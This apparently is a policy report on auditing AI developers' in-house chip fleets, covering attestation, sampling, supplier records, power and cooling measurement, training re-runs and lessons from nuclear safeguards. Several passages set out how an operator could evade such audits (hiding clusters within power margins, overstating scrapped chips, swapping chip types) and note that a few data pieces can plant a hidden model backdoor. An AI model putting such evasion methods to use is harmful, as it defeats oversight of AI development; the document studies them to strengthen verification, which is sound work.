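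The auditors reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws could have let an attacker overload the system. The third was that the timing of requests might reveal which user had sent them. None of the findings concerned the TPU hardware, but the detailed reviews did not include it, so this is weak evidence that the hardware is sound.

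Google's instructions for tracing a program to its source did not explain how to confirm that the right key had signed it, so an auditor who followed them could have accepted a signature from any key, including an attacker's. Anderson and colleagues also could not immediately tell whether the log covered every configuration file that might affect security.

On several points, the auditors had to take Google's word. They lacked permission to examine Google's internal crash-reporting system, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that crashing three programs did not save a copy of their memory. Google said that only those three programs handled users' raw data, but the auditors could not feasibly check the others. At the time, only Google and auditors it gave internal access to could verify whether someone had compromised the system.

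Google published hashes of the application programs in a public ledger before using them. As of November 2025, it also planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, expand access to its programs and code, and pay researchers who found vulnerabilities. External inspection would help a regulator most, because the regulator would no longer have to rely on Google's server to check the replies. It would still have to trust Google's registry and the TPU's design.

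### Why proof of privacy is not proof of compliance

Apple and Google built these systems to protect users' privacy, not to report computing use to a regulator. The Google system deletes a user's data when the session ends, removes sensitive details from logs and hides which user sent a request. A regulator would want some lasting records, which could be totals of computing use with no information about individual users. But Google would have to design that function and then protect it against Google's own management.

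A regulator checking Google's chips would also have less leverage than an iPhone checking a server. The iPhone can withhold a user's data from a server that fails the check, but a regulator holds nothing that a TPU needs for training. If Google stopped sending attestations, its chips would continue to work unless they needed a license to run, so the regulator would have to rely on fines or a court order.

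An iPhone only has to check the server that will handle its request, but a regulator would also want to know about any TPUs that Google had left out of the system.

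## Auditing an in-house fleet from outside

An auditor could learn a lot about Google's TPUs without any new function in the chips. The auditor would have three questions to answer, each harder than the last: whether the TPUs Google has declared are in its data centers, whether Google has others it has not declared, and what the chips have been computing.

### Checking the declared chips

Google probably has well over a million TPUs, too many to check one by one, so an auditor would pick some at random from Google's list. The formula for finding altered chips in a sample works for missing ones too. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips are missing, each pick lands on a chip that is present with a probability of 1 − *f*, so the chance that *n* picks reveal at least one gap is

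1 − (1 − f)^n

With 1% missing, 300 checks again give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item. If a fraction *f* is missing, the auditor needs roughly 3/*f* checks for the same chance, which is 60 checks if 5% are missing and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

The formula does not depend on fleet size, so a sample of 300 works as well for a million chips as for 10,000, and this part of an audit would take little work. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, which is more than a full Ironwood pod. An auditor would need about 3,000 checks to detect the loss of 1,000 chips from a fleet of a million.

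The formula also requires the checks to be independent. Chips would probably go missing a rack at a time, so an auditor who checks every chip in one rack learns little more than by checking one of them. The auditor should spread the checks over many racks and sites, and announce them at the last minute so that nobody has time to move chips between sites. A serial number on a circuit board is weak evidence, so the auditor would also want each chip to identify itself with a signed reply or run a short test job.

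A sample of this kind cannot reveal undeclared chips, because the auditor draws it from Google's list. If Google had a million TPUs and declared 900,000, every declared chip could be in place, including all 300 in the sample, and the audit would still miss the other 100,000.

### Looking for undeclared chips

To find chips that Google has left out, the auditor needs information from somebody else. Several sources are available, each with its own errors.

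| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's production and packaging records | How many working TPUs left the factory | Faulty chips, spares and chips in transit blur the count |
| Broadcom's shipments and invoices | How many TPUs Google bought | Published revenue gives only a rough figure, so the auditor needs the invoices |
| Customs data | Shipments that enter a country | Tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, and chips made and installed in one country never appear |
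| Electricity and cooling | Sites that use more power than their declared chips need | Nobody can predict the expected power exactly |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | They cannot show which chips are inside, and can miss underground sites |
| Staff interviews | Undeclared rooms, sites or projects | People may lie or may not know |

Production records are the most promising source of evidence, because so few companies handle an in-house accelerator. TSMC makes the TPU, Broadcom orders it and Google takes delivery, so all three should have matching counts of the same chips. The makers of high-bandwidth memory could supply a fourth count, since each accelerator needs a fixed number of memory stacks and nearly all of them come from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Comparing these records is called material accountancy. Google could falsify its own books, but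 hiding 10,000 TPUs would also require false records at its suppliers, which have their own shareholders and auditors.

Merchant chips are harder to trace. Nvidia said in early 2026 that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide that share among the five, and has no full breakdown of who owns the rest. TPUs have an obvious owner, but their total number is uncertain. Epoch AI infers from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. If Google had spent all of that on Ironwood at Epoch AI's estimated prices, it would have bought between 820,000 and 1.3 million chips. An auditor with the invoices could determine the actual number.

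But TSMC and Broadcom would have little reason to open their records without a legal order or Google's consent. The comparison is also easier for new chips than for old ones. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. They expect chips already in use to be a challenge, though owners might be able to account for many of them retrospectively.

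Satellite images are more useful for choosing where to look than for counting. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement, because a determined state could put a data center underground or under water. But hiding it that way would involve more people who could talk, such as employees of the few companies that know how to build underwater data centers. Data centers also need specialized parts besides AI chips, so an auditor could ask the suppliers of those parts about orders that match no declared site.

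Interviews can reach people whom a company might forget to brief. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests interviewing heating and cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers. Baker and colleagues count 1,254 contributors listed in Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models, and such lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

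Baker and colleagues would require many employees to make regular, brief visits to an office that the verifier controls. Because all of them go, a visit does not identify anyone as an informer. They warn that the method may become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering, since fewer people would then know about any one project.

### A hidden cluster on a 100-megawatt site

Electricity meters are accurate, but an auditor also has to work out how much electricity the declared chips should have used. That depends on the type of work, the speed of the chips, the cooling equipment and even the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day because of temperature changes.

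*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. At that rate, a 100 MW site could hold about 77,000 of them. If an auditor can predict the site's consumption to within 10%, a hidden cluster drawing 10 MW would fall inside the margin and could contain about 7,700 H100s. At 34% of their peak speed, these chips would perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 44 days. They would need nearly 15 months to reach 10^26.

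The 10% is only an illustration. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms, so nobody yet knows what margin a regulator should allow. The same percentage also leaves room for more hidden chips on a larger site, since 10% of a 1,000 MW campus is 100 MW, enough for 77,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so after three years the same 10 MW could support roughly four times as much computing.

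Cooling offers a second measurement, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The heat that cooling water carries away is

heat = flow of water × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

A site needs about 2,400 liters of water a second to remove 100 MW of heat if the water warms by 10°C. If the thermometers are off by half a degree, the estimate of heat removed is off by 5%, or 5 MW. Cooling measurements could therefore expose a tampered electricity meter, but not a small cluster.

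An inspector might notice 7,700 extra chips more easily by walking through the building than by reading its meters. Google could instead put the chips in a separate building, which would make the 100 MW site's meters irrelevant. But that building would need its own power supply, and only about 500 data centers in the world had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023, so inspectors could visit a good share of them.

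### What the logs can show

A company can also misuse chips that it has declared. Google's scheduling software assigns jobs to chips and has to track which chips each job is using. An auditor with access to these logs could add up the chip-hours of each job and ask Google to explain the large ones. Some explanations would be implausible even before the auditor checked them, such as Baker and colleagues' example of a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

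If Google chained the log entries together and gave the auditor the latest code every hour, it would have to decide whether to falsify an entry when the job ran, before it knew which jobs the auditor would ask about. The auditor could also compare the log with power readings from individual racks to see whether chips Google had listed as idle were busy.

The harder check is whether a declared job really needed all the time that the log gives it. Baker and colleagues suggest this calculation:

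chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose again that five Ironwood pods work for 90 days, or about 99.5 million chip-hours, and that Google declares a single training run of 2.8 × 10^26 operations. At 34% utilization, that run would account for all the chip-hours. But if Google's engineers had reached 40%, the run would have needed only 85% of them, and the other 15 million could have trained a secret model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold. An auditor could guard against this by assuming 50% utilization, but then an honest company that had reached only 34% would appear to be hiding about a third of its chip-hours.

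Utilization is hard to guess from outside. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports it for one small language model trained on H100s with ordinary, well-optimized software. It was 40.5% on one server with eight chips but fell to 26.6% on six servers because the connection between them was slow. Baker and colleagues suggest also measuring the chips' physical behavior, since a change that makes training more efficient might also change the pattern of power use, but they acknowledge that an operator might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

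### Recording what enters and leaves

Traffic between the TPUs in a pod is hard to tap because it travels over a dedicated network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility for checking.

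The design is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster unnoticed. Google could still train a secret model inside the cluster, but sending it out over a tapped wire would leave a hash that Google might have to explain. The design also addresses subtler routes, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. It relies partly on passive splitters, which divert some of the light from an optical fiber, and needs no processor that both sides must trust.

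The operator would have to let outsiders fit the taps, and would have to store the traffic for as long as the auditor might ask for it. The taps would not detect someone carrying a storage drive out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have only specified the design.

### Repeating part of a training run

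An auditor can test a developer's account most directly by re-running a sample of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, trains the first on the data the developer says it used between them, and checks whether it turns into the second.

The auditor needs the developer's checkpoints, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The auditor would supply and run the machines, and the developer would control what information left the room.

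An honest, correct run may still fail an exact comparison, as *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic, points out. This is because computers round their results. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it first added the two 0.4s to get 0.8, the total would be 100.8, which it would round to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly, and the differences can build up over a run.

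Auditors could accept an approximate match. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. But a cheat could hide some changes within the tolerance, so other researchers have tried to remove the differences.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer gives the auditor extra information about rounding, so that the auditor can get the same result on a different type of GPU. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares the two final models. If they differ, the two sides compare their models from halfway through the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 comparisons find the exact step where the runs diverged. This settles the dispute, but the auditor has to pay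 for a second complete run.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn made it possible to check individual training steps. They fixed the order of every sum and of all the training data, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about 28 days. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Anyone can repeat a step on one ordinary machine, even an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the same result.

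The published figures imply a run of about 85,000 steps. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 16 minutes to repeat a step. An auditor who had the model's state before each chosen step could therefore check 300 steps in a little over three days, and would have a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the run's steps were false. If the developer had tampered with only one step, the chance would be about 0.4%. A few pieces of data can create a hidden backdoor, which a sample could easily miss, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to cover the whole run between them. A regulator concerned with the size of the run can rely on a sample, because a large lie about size would affect many steps.

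This software trained the model at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software on the same 48 chips. Combining the servers' results in a fixed order took 13% longer than the standard method with two servers and about 3.5 times as long with six, partly because the fixed-order method works best when the number of servers is a power of two. Large clusters may need a better method. The software runs on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, but Google would have to produce an equivalent for TPUs. No frontier developer is likely to accept a fivefold slowdown, so approximate matches look more practical for now.

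An auditor might also struggle to get independent hardware. Anyone can buy or rent H100s, but TPUs come from Google, which could have built in a way to deceive the auditor. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that imitating an AI chip in software would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead convert its code to run on chips the auditor trusts, and the auditor could accept closely matching results.

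Developers could try to pass the test without doing the declared training, for example by writing code that copies finished weights out of the "data" or by joining pieces of different runs. Baker and colleagues recommend several defenses, including a random starting point and a random order for the data, which make it hard to prepare a false history in advance.

Checking for a random starting point would also help expose the lie in which management reports one run of 2.8 × 10^26 operations as four smaller ones. Four separate runs would each begin with random numbers, but three of these would begin with a partly trained model. Google would then have to admit that those three continued earlier work, or invent a false history for each.

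Auditors can test claims about inference too, by rerunning a random sample of users' requests. A developer could exaggerate its inference by claiming to have done the same work many times, so auditors would have to look for duplicates. Repeating declared work does not directly reveal runs that the developer never declared. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved technical problems.

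### Existing audits, and who pays for them

Large technology companies already undergo several kinds of audit. The newest began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, almost the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to embed independent evaluators in the company.

| Audit | Scope | Access | Who pays |
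|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over security and, if it chooses, related matters such as privacy | Records, staff and tests of the controls | The company |
| FedRAMP | Security of cloud services for US federal agencies | Documents, interviews and technical tests | The cloud provider |
| Financial audit | Whether the accounts are accurate enough for investors | Books, contracts, stock and confirmations from outsiders | The company |
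| METR at Anthropic | Risks of the models, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | No general rule yet for funding evaluators |

SOC 2 and FedRAMP audits don't check whether a company has undeclared chips or what its chips have computed. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm tests whether security controls work, usually over several months. The company defines the system that the auditors examine, so it could leave out a secret cluster. FedRAMP gives the government more control, because the government sets the requirements and an agency decides whether to authorize the service. But a company could still train an unreported model in a data center that meets every security requirement.

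Financial auditors' methods come closest to the right ones, because auditors inspect stock and ask suppliers and customers to confirm transactions. But their standard of accuracy is too loose. A common rule of thumb treats an error below about 5% of pre-tax profit as too small to matter to investors. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, and 5% of that is $6 billion, enough to buy 400,000 to 600,000 Ironwood chips at Epoch AI's estimated prices.

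Companies pay for their own financial audits too, but US law limits the influence this gives them. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, the auditor is barred from selling the company many other services, the lead partner must change every five years, and a public board inspects the audit firms. AI evaluators have no comparable system. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but Anthropic wrote that rule and chose the evaluators.

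METR's terms are fairly strong for a voluntary arrangement. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from METR's findings but cannot veto them, and METR can publicly object to the removals. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access for other evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

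Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that fear would limit what an auditor could learn from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

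Embedded evaluators could become useful for checking in-house fleets. Anthropic considers information about its computing and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and one reason it gives for admitting evaluators is that they can see material the public cannot. Because Anthropic trains models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, METR could compare Anthropic's records with those of Google and Amazon if its work extended to chip-hours. Google runs its own chips, so an evaluator there would have no separate cloud provider's records to compare and would need the scheduling logs and suppliers' invoices instead.

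### How much assurance each purpose needs

An audit to prevent diversion can be fairly simple. The exporting government wants to know that the chips are still where the company said they were and that barred customers are not using them. Google loses money if someone steals its TPUs, so it has little reason to deceive the auditor about their location. Random checks with a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, and an audit of customer records, would probably be enough. An ordinary accounting firm could do the work, even if Google paid for it.

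Domestic oversight of AI development requires a stricter standard, because Google itself may have something to hide. The accuracy an audit needs depends on the compute threshold. At 34% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 16,400 Ironwood chips. That is 1.6% of a fleet of a million, a discrepancy that production records might be accurate enough to reveal. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, the auditor would have to notice about 1,640 chips, or 0.16%, which ordinary errors in counting spares and repairs could easily conceal.

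Declared chips leave a much larger gap. If an auditor cannot tell 34% utilization from 40%, then 15% of the time on a million chips is unaccounted for, the equivalent of 150,000 chips. The auditor could not rule out secret training on such a fleet from logs and meters alone. The regulator would need powers to question staff and re-run samples of declared work, and it should choose the auditor itself. Even then, it would be reasonably confident about very large runs and much less so about runs near the threshold.

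For an agreement between states, the auditor also has to convince a government that suspects Google, its suppliers and Washington of working together. China would not accept an accounting firm hired by Google, and it might not trust TSMC's records either. It would want its own inspectors, satellites and informants, and hardware it trusted for the re-runs. Baker and colleagues think that observing chips from outside suits rules that can tolerate a significant error, where a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does no great harm. Such audits could support a limit on training runs too large to fit within the margin of error. That margin would become more dangerous as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing.

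## Facility accounts and item tags in nuclear safeguards and arms control

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience checking inventories whose owners may be lying. Their two main methods roughly match the two positions on in-house accelerators. In material accountancy, a nuclear plant keeps records of its stock, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. An operator obligation would work much the same way. In item-level tagging, each controlled object, such as a missile, has a unique identifier that inspectors can read. This is closer to a chip-level feature, although a missile's identifier can be as simple as a production number.

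### How nuclear accounts work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use their civilian uranium and plutonium to make weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare this material and let the agency verify it.

The accounts divide nuclear sites into material balance areas. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines these as areas where inspectors or staff can measure everything that enters or leaves, and the stock inside. The plant's staff record every receipt, shipment and loss, along with operating data, such as a reactor's heat output, that inspectors can compare with the accounts. At regular intervals, often once a year, the staff list and measure everything in the area. The country reports the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the plant's records and check the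 material themselves.

Much of this checking is simple. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes inspectors counting items and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. They also use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. (Mauricio Baker later led the study of AI agreements by Baker, Kulp and colleagues.)

Each accounting period ends with a balance:

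material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Receipts include plutonium that a reactor produced, and removals include material lost through radioactive decay. A positive result means the plant has less material than its records show.

The IAEA judges a shortfall against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also need to discover a loss in time to act on it. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium in used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors need to check more often when the material can be converted faster.

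Seals and cameras reduce inspectors' work between visits. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors can assume the contents have not changed since the last measurement. Some reactors run for 18 months without refueling, and inspectors can rely on the seal during that time instead of checking the fuel inside. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure the material again, although the break does not prove theft.

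### Weighing powder and counting fuel assemblies

The meaning of the balance depends on the type of plant. At most reactors, nuclear material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, that stay intact. Inspectors can count and identify them, so the material unaccounted for should be zero.

Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases have to measure their stock, and every measurement has some error. Material also sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% when a uranium enrichment plant closes its balance and about 1% for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. (These figures are standard deviations, a measure of typical error.)

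Suppose a plant separates 800 kg of plutonium a year, and its measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percent. That is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Even if nothing were stolen, the plant would appear to have lost at least 8 kg in about one year out of six. Inspectors therefore cannot treat every shortfall of that size as a theft, and a thief could hide a real one among the errors. Seals, cameras and more frequent balances help reduce this problem.

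### Identifiers on missiles and bombers

A missile can be given a serial number because, unlike a powder, it is a large object that stays in one piece. The first arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count missiles. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to count this way than missiles that travel on trucks or trains, which is presumably why START, signed in 1991, required identifiers only on long-range missiles for mobile launchers.

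The identifier was a non-repeating production number, according to the US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty. The country that owned the missile applied the number with its own technology and gave the other side a list. The US State Department's *Notification Protocol* required each country to report changes to its stock within five days, including the location and number of any mobile missile involved. Inspectors could then read the numbers on site.

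Such a list makes cheating riskier because every missile that inspectors see has to match an entry, so finding a single extra one can expose the violation. Without identifiers, a country with a secret extra missile can claim that it is one of those it has declared.

New START, which took effect in 2011, extended identifiers to all long-range missiles based on land or submarines and to all heavy bombers. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol* prohibited changing an identifier once a country had applied it. Inspectors could read identifiers on both eliminated missiles and those still in service, which made it harder for a country to keep a missile it had reported as destroyed.

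New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. A missile's identifier could not show how many warheads it carried, so inspectors also chose individual missiles and examined their reentry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads. Identifiers could not reveal a missile hidden in a place that inspectors did not visit and satellites did not observe.

The system also depended on continued access. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* records that the two countries agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. The extension expired in February 2026.

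### What Iraq left out of its accounts

IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material in the 1980s, while Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons in places they did not inspect, including other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research center they visited. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Baker writes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The accounts for its declared material could have balanced throughout.

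The IAEA already had the right and the duty to cover all the material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, but it had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 it began a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 this led to the Model Additional Protocol, the template for an extra agreement that countries can accept. Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit almost any location in the country and have wide authority to interview people in its nuclear program. They can also wipe surfaces and test the wipes for particles of uranium or plutonium.

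The Additional Protocol lets the IAEA draw a broader conclusion. For 2021, the agency found that all nuclear material in 72 countries had remained in peaceful use. For 45 countries without a protocol, it could conclude this only about declared material, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a project of Hiroshima Prefecture. Baker finds no known major failure of the system under Additional Protocols, but few countries are known to have tested it, and an undiscovered violation would not be in the record.

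A false declaration can still help inspectors, because a liar has to keep the details consistent with other evidence. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, and told the IAEA that it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

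Both positions on in-house accelerators are open to the problem the IAEA had in Iraq. Google's accounts could balance at every declared data center while it trained a model somewhere else, and meters in the declared TPUs would not detect that training. A law that let auditors visit only registered sites would repeat the IAEA's mistake. Auditors would also need powers to enter unregistered buildings, question suppliers and interview staff.

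### A balance for a million chips

Accelerators are separate items, so a correct account of them should balance exactly. Suppose that Google starts a year with 1,000,000 Ironwood chips, receives 200,000, sells 50,000 and scraps 30,000. Its books should then show

1,000,000 + 200,000 − 50,000 − 30,000 = 1,120,000 chips

If a full count finds 1,119,400, then 600 chips are missing. Their combined TPP is 600 × 36,912, or about 22 million.

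The shortfall is only 0.05% of the fleet, well below the measurement error at any of the nuclear plants described above, but even a small discrepancy among countable items needs an explanation. It could be innocent. Staff might have recorded a delivery twice or missed some chips that were away for repair. The IAEA also treats a discrepancy among countable items as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake.

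A regulator could set a significant quantity for chips too, such as the number of Ironwood chips that could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in 90 days, which is about 1,640. At the same speed per chip, the 600 missing chips would need about eight months to reach that threshold and almost seven years to reach 10^26 operations. But if 600 more went missing every year, the total would pass 1,640 in the third year. The IAEA adds up balances over several periods, which can reveal such slow losses.

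An annual count might also come too late. Someone who took 1,640 chips just after one count could finish a 90-day run about nine months before the next. If auditors made extra checks during the year, as nuclear inspectors do, fewer chips would stay missing for long.

Google could treat each data center as a separate balance area, so that an auditor could trace a discrepancy to a particular site. A transfer between data centers would appear as a removal in one account and a receipt in the other, and the auditor could compare the two.

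The IAEA's glossary lists ways to conceal missing nuclear material. Most have an equivalent for chips.

| Method | What a dishonest Google could do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate removals | Record 30,600 chips as scrapped instead of 30,000 | Serial numbers of scrapped chips, or watching their destruction |
| Understate receipts | Leave 600 delivered chips out of the books | Broadcom's shipping records |
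| Borrow items for the inspection | Move chips to another site before auditors count them there | Counts at several sites on the same day, or serial numbers |
| Substitute less valuable items | Put older chips in place of Ironwood chips | Checking the type of chip, or running a test job |

Overstating scrap may be the easiest of these. If Google had recorded 600 extra chips as scrapped, an error of only 2% in the scrap figure, its books would have shown 1,119,400 chips and matched the count exactly. An account can therefore balance and still be false, and finding the error requires checking removals as carefully as the remaining stock.

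Swapping chips can defeat a chip count even if every entry for receipts and removals is true. Google's older v5p chip has a TPP of 7,344 at 16 bits. Replacing 600 Ironwood chips with 600 undeclared v5p chips would leave the count unchanged but remove about 17.7 million TPP from the fleet. Google would therefore need a separate account for each type of chip.

### Tagging chips without electronics

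START suggests that tagging chips would require no new electronic feature. Google could give a regulator a list of every TPU's serial number, type and location, and report changes within five days. Auditors could arrive at short notice and compare a random sample of chips with the list. If 600 chips were missing, a full check of the serial numbers would show which ones, and Google's records should show where they were last. Serial numbers would also reveal a swap between two chips of the same type, which a count would miss.

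A number printed on a chip can be hard to read, because a heat sink or cooling plate usually covers the chip. START inspectors had a similar problem with missiles, which often stayed inside their launch canisters, so they usually read the number on the canister. For missiles built after the treaty was signed, the owner also had to number the missile itself and declare which canister it belonged in. Google could declare which chips were on each circuit board. Auditors would read the numbers on the boards and ask Google to uncover a few of the chips.

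Seals could make the boards harder to tamper with. A seal across a board and its cooling plate would break if someone removed the plate to replace a chip. The IAEA's single-use seals have a number and a unique pattern, so a counterfeiter would have to copy both. Sealing a whole rack would take fewer seals, but every repair would break the seal. The IAEA also has electronic seals that record each opening, and some countries let plant staff attach them to shipments. Data center technicians could use such seals without waiting for an auditor.

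The main difficulty is scale. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and a fleet of a million TPUs is more than 1,400 times as large. Sampling would make the number of checks manageable, but Google would still have to keep a million entries up to date.

A list of this kind should begin at the factory. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed up to 30 monitors outside some of each other's missile assembly plants, and under START the monitors learned the number of each new mobile missile before it left the plant. They also checked any vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile. Similar gate checks would work less well at a data center because a single chip fits in a bag, though they might stop a truckload of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry and a documented chain of custody that would track chips from production to the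 organization that uses them. For TPUs, the record could begin when a finished chip leaves the packaging plant, before Google takes delivery.

Google would probably apply the identifiers itself, or have its suppliers do it. START and New START let each country do the same, even though the two suspected each other. Such identifiers can still be useful because the owner has to declare them before knowing which items inspectors will check. Auditors would find it harder to trust a usage meter made by the owner, because they have no list to compare its readings with.

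A printed number is easy to copy. Google could put the same number on two TPUs, show one to auditors and keep the other elsewhere. Auditors would notice only if they found both, or if production records showed that the factory had made more chips than Google had declared. A private key inside the chip would be much harder to copy, and a reply signed with that key would let auditors check the chip remotely. Electronic identity would make tagging cheaper and allow more frequent checks. But TPUs that already contain a root of trust with such a key would not need another feature for this purpose.

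### Where the comparison breaks down

Plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, whereas data centers replace their accelerators within years. In the example, chips entering or leaving the fleet during the year equal 28% of the opening stock, which creates many chances for mistakes and false entries. Broken chips create more, because they may go back to a supplier for repair or replacement. But stolen chips lose much of their value as newer ones appear, and a new accounting system would cover most of the world's useful chips within a few years, even if it never traced the older ones.

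One significant quantity of plutonium, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg, might be enough for a bomb, and one extra missile would violate a treaty if a country was already at its limit. A single TPU is of little use for training a frontier model, so a regulator could tolerate the loss of dozens or even hundreds of chips. This makes accountancy easier for accelerators than for plutonium. But the number of missing chips that matters will fall over time, because newer chips are faster and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The regulator would therefore have to revise its significant quantity regularly, whereas the IAEA's figure depends on the physics of a bomb.

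The most serious difference is that chips can be used to do harm without going missing. A country has to take plutonium out of civilian use to put it in a weapon, so inspectors look for missing material. Google could train a forbidden model on its declared TPUs without moving any of them, so the accounts would show no missing chips and every serial number would match.

Nuclear inspectors also have to check whether declared equipment is being put to undeclared uses. A country could secretly make plutonium in a declared research reactor, or rearrange centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel to enrich it for weapons. At some research reactors, the IAEA measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, which can show whether the country might have made a substantial amount of plutonium. The heat from a data center shows roughly how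 much computation the chips have done, but it doesn't show what they computed.

Misuse of a nuclear plant also creates physical material that inspectors may find later, and even a few particles can reveal what happened. Training a model creates a file, and Ansari points out that people can copy and distribute models without the physical constraints on nuclear material. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot find them as they might find plutonium.

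Ansari pairs some nuclear methods with AI counterparts, and compares monitoring a data center's electricity to searching for nuclear particles. The comparison is loose, because particles can reveal work that ended before the inspectors arrived. A meter installed today cannot show what a data center was doing last year, so an auditor would have to trust older electricity records for that.

Accounts and tags therefore work well for preventing diversion, because a government mostly needs to know where the chips are. For domestic oversight or an agreement that limits training, they would only show which chips the auditor had to ask about.

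### Baker's case for the comparison and its critics

Baker's plan assumes that mechanisms built into advanced chips would provide evidence about training, while inspectors would confirm that the chips were at known sites and that nobody had tampered with the mechanisms. His comparison with nuclear weapons therefore supports combining facility accounts with chip-level features in a treaty, and gives little support to relying on accounts alone.

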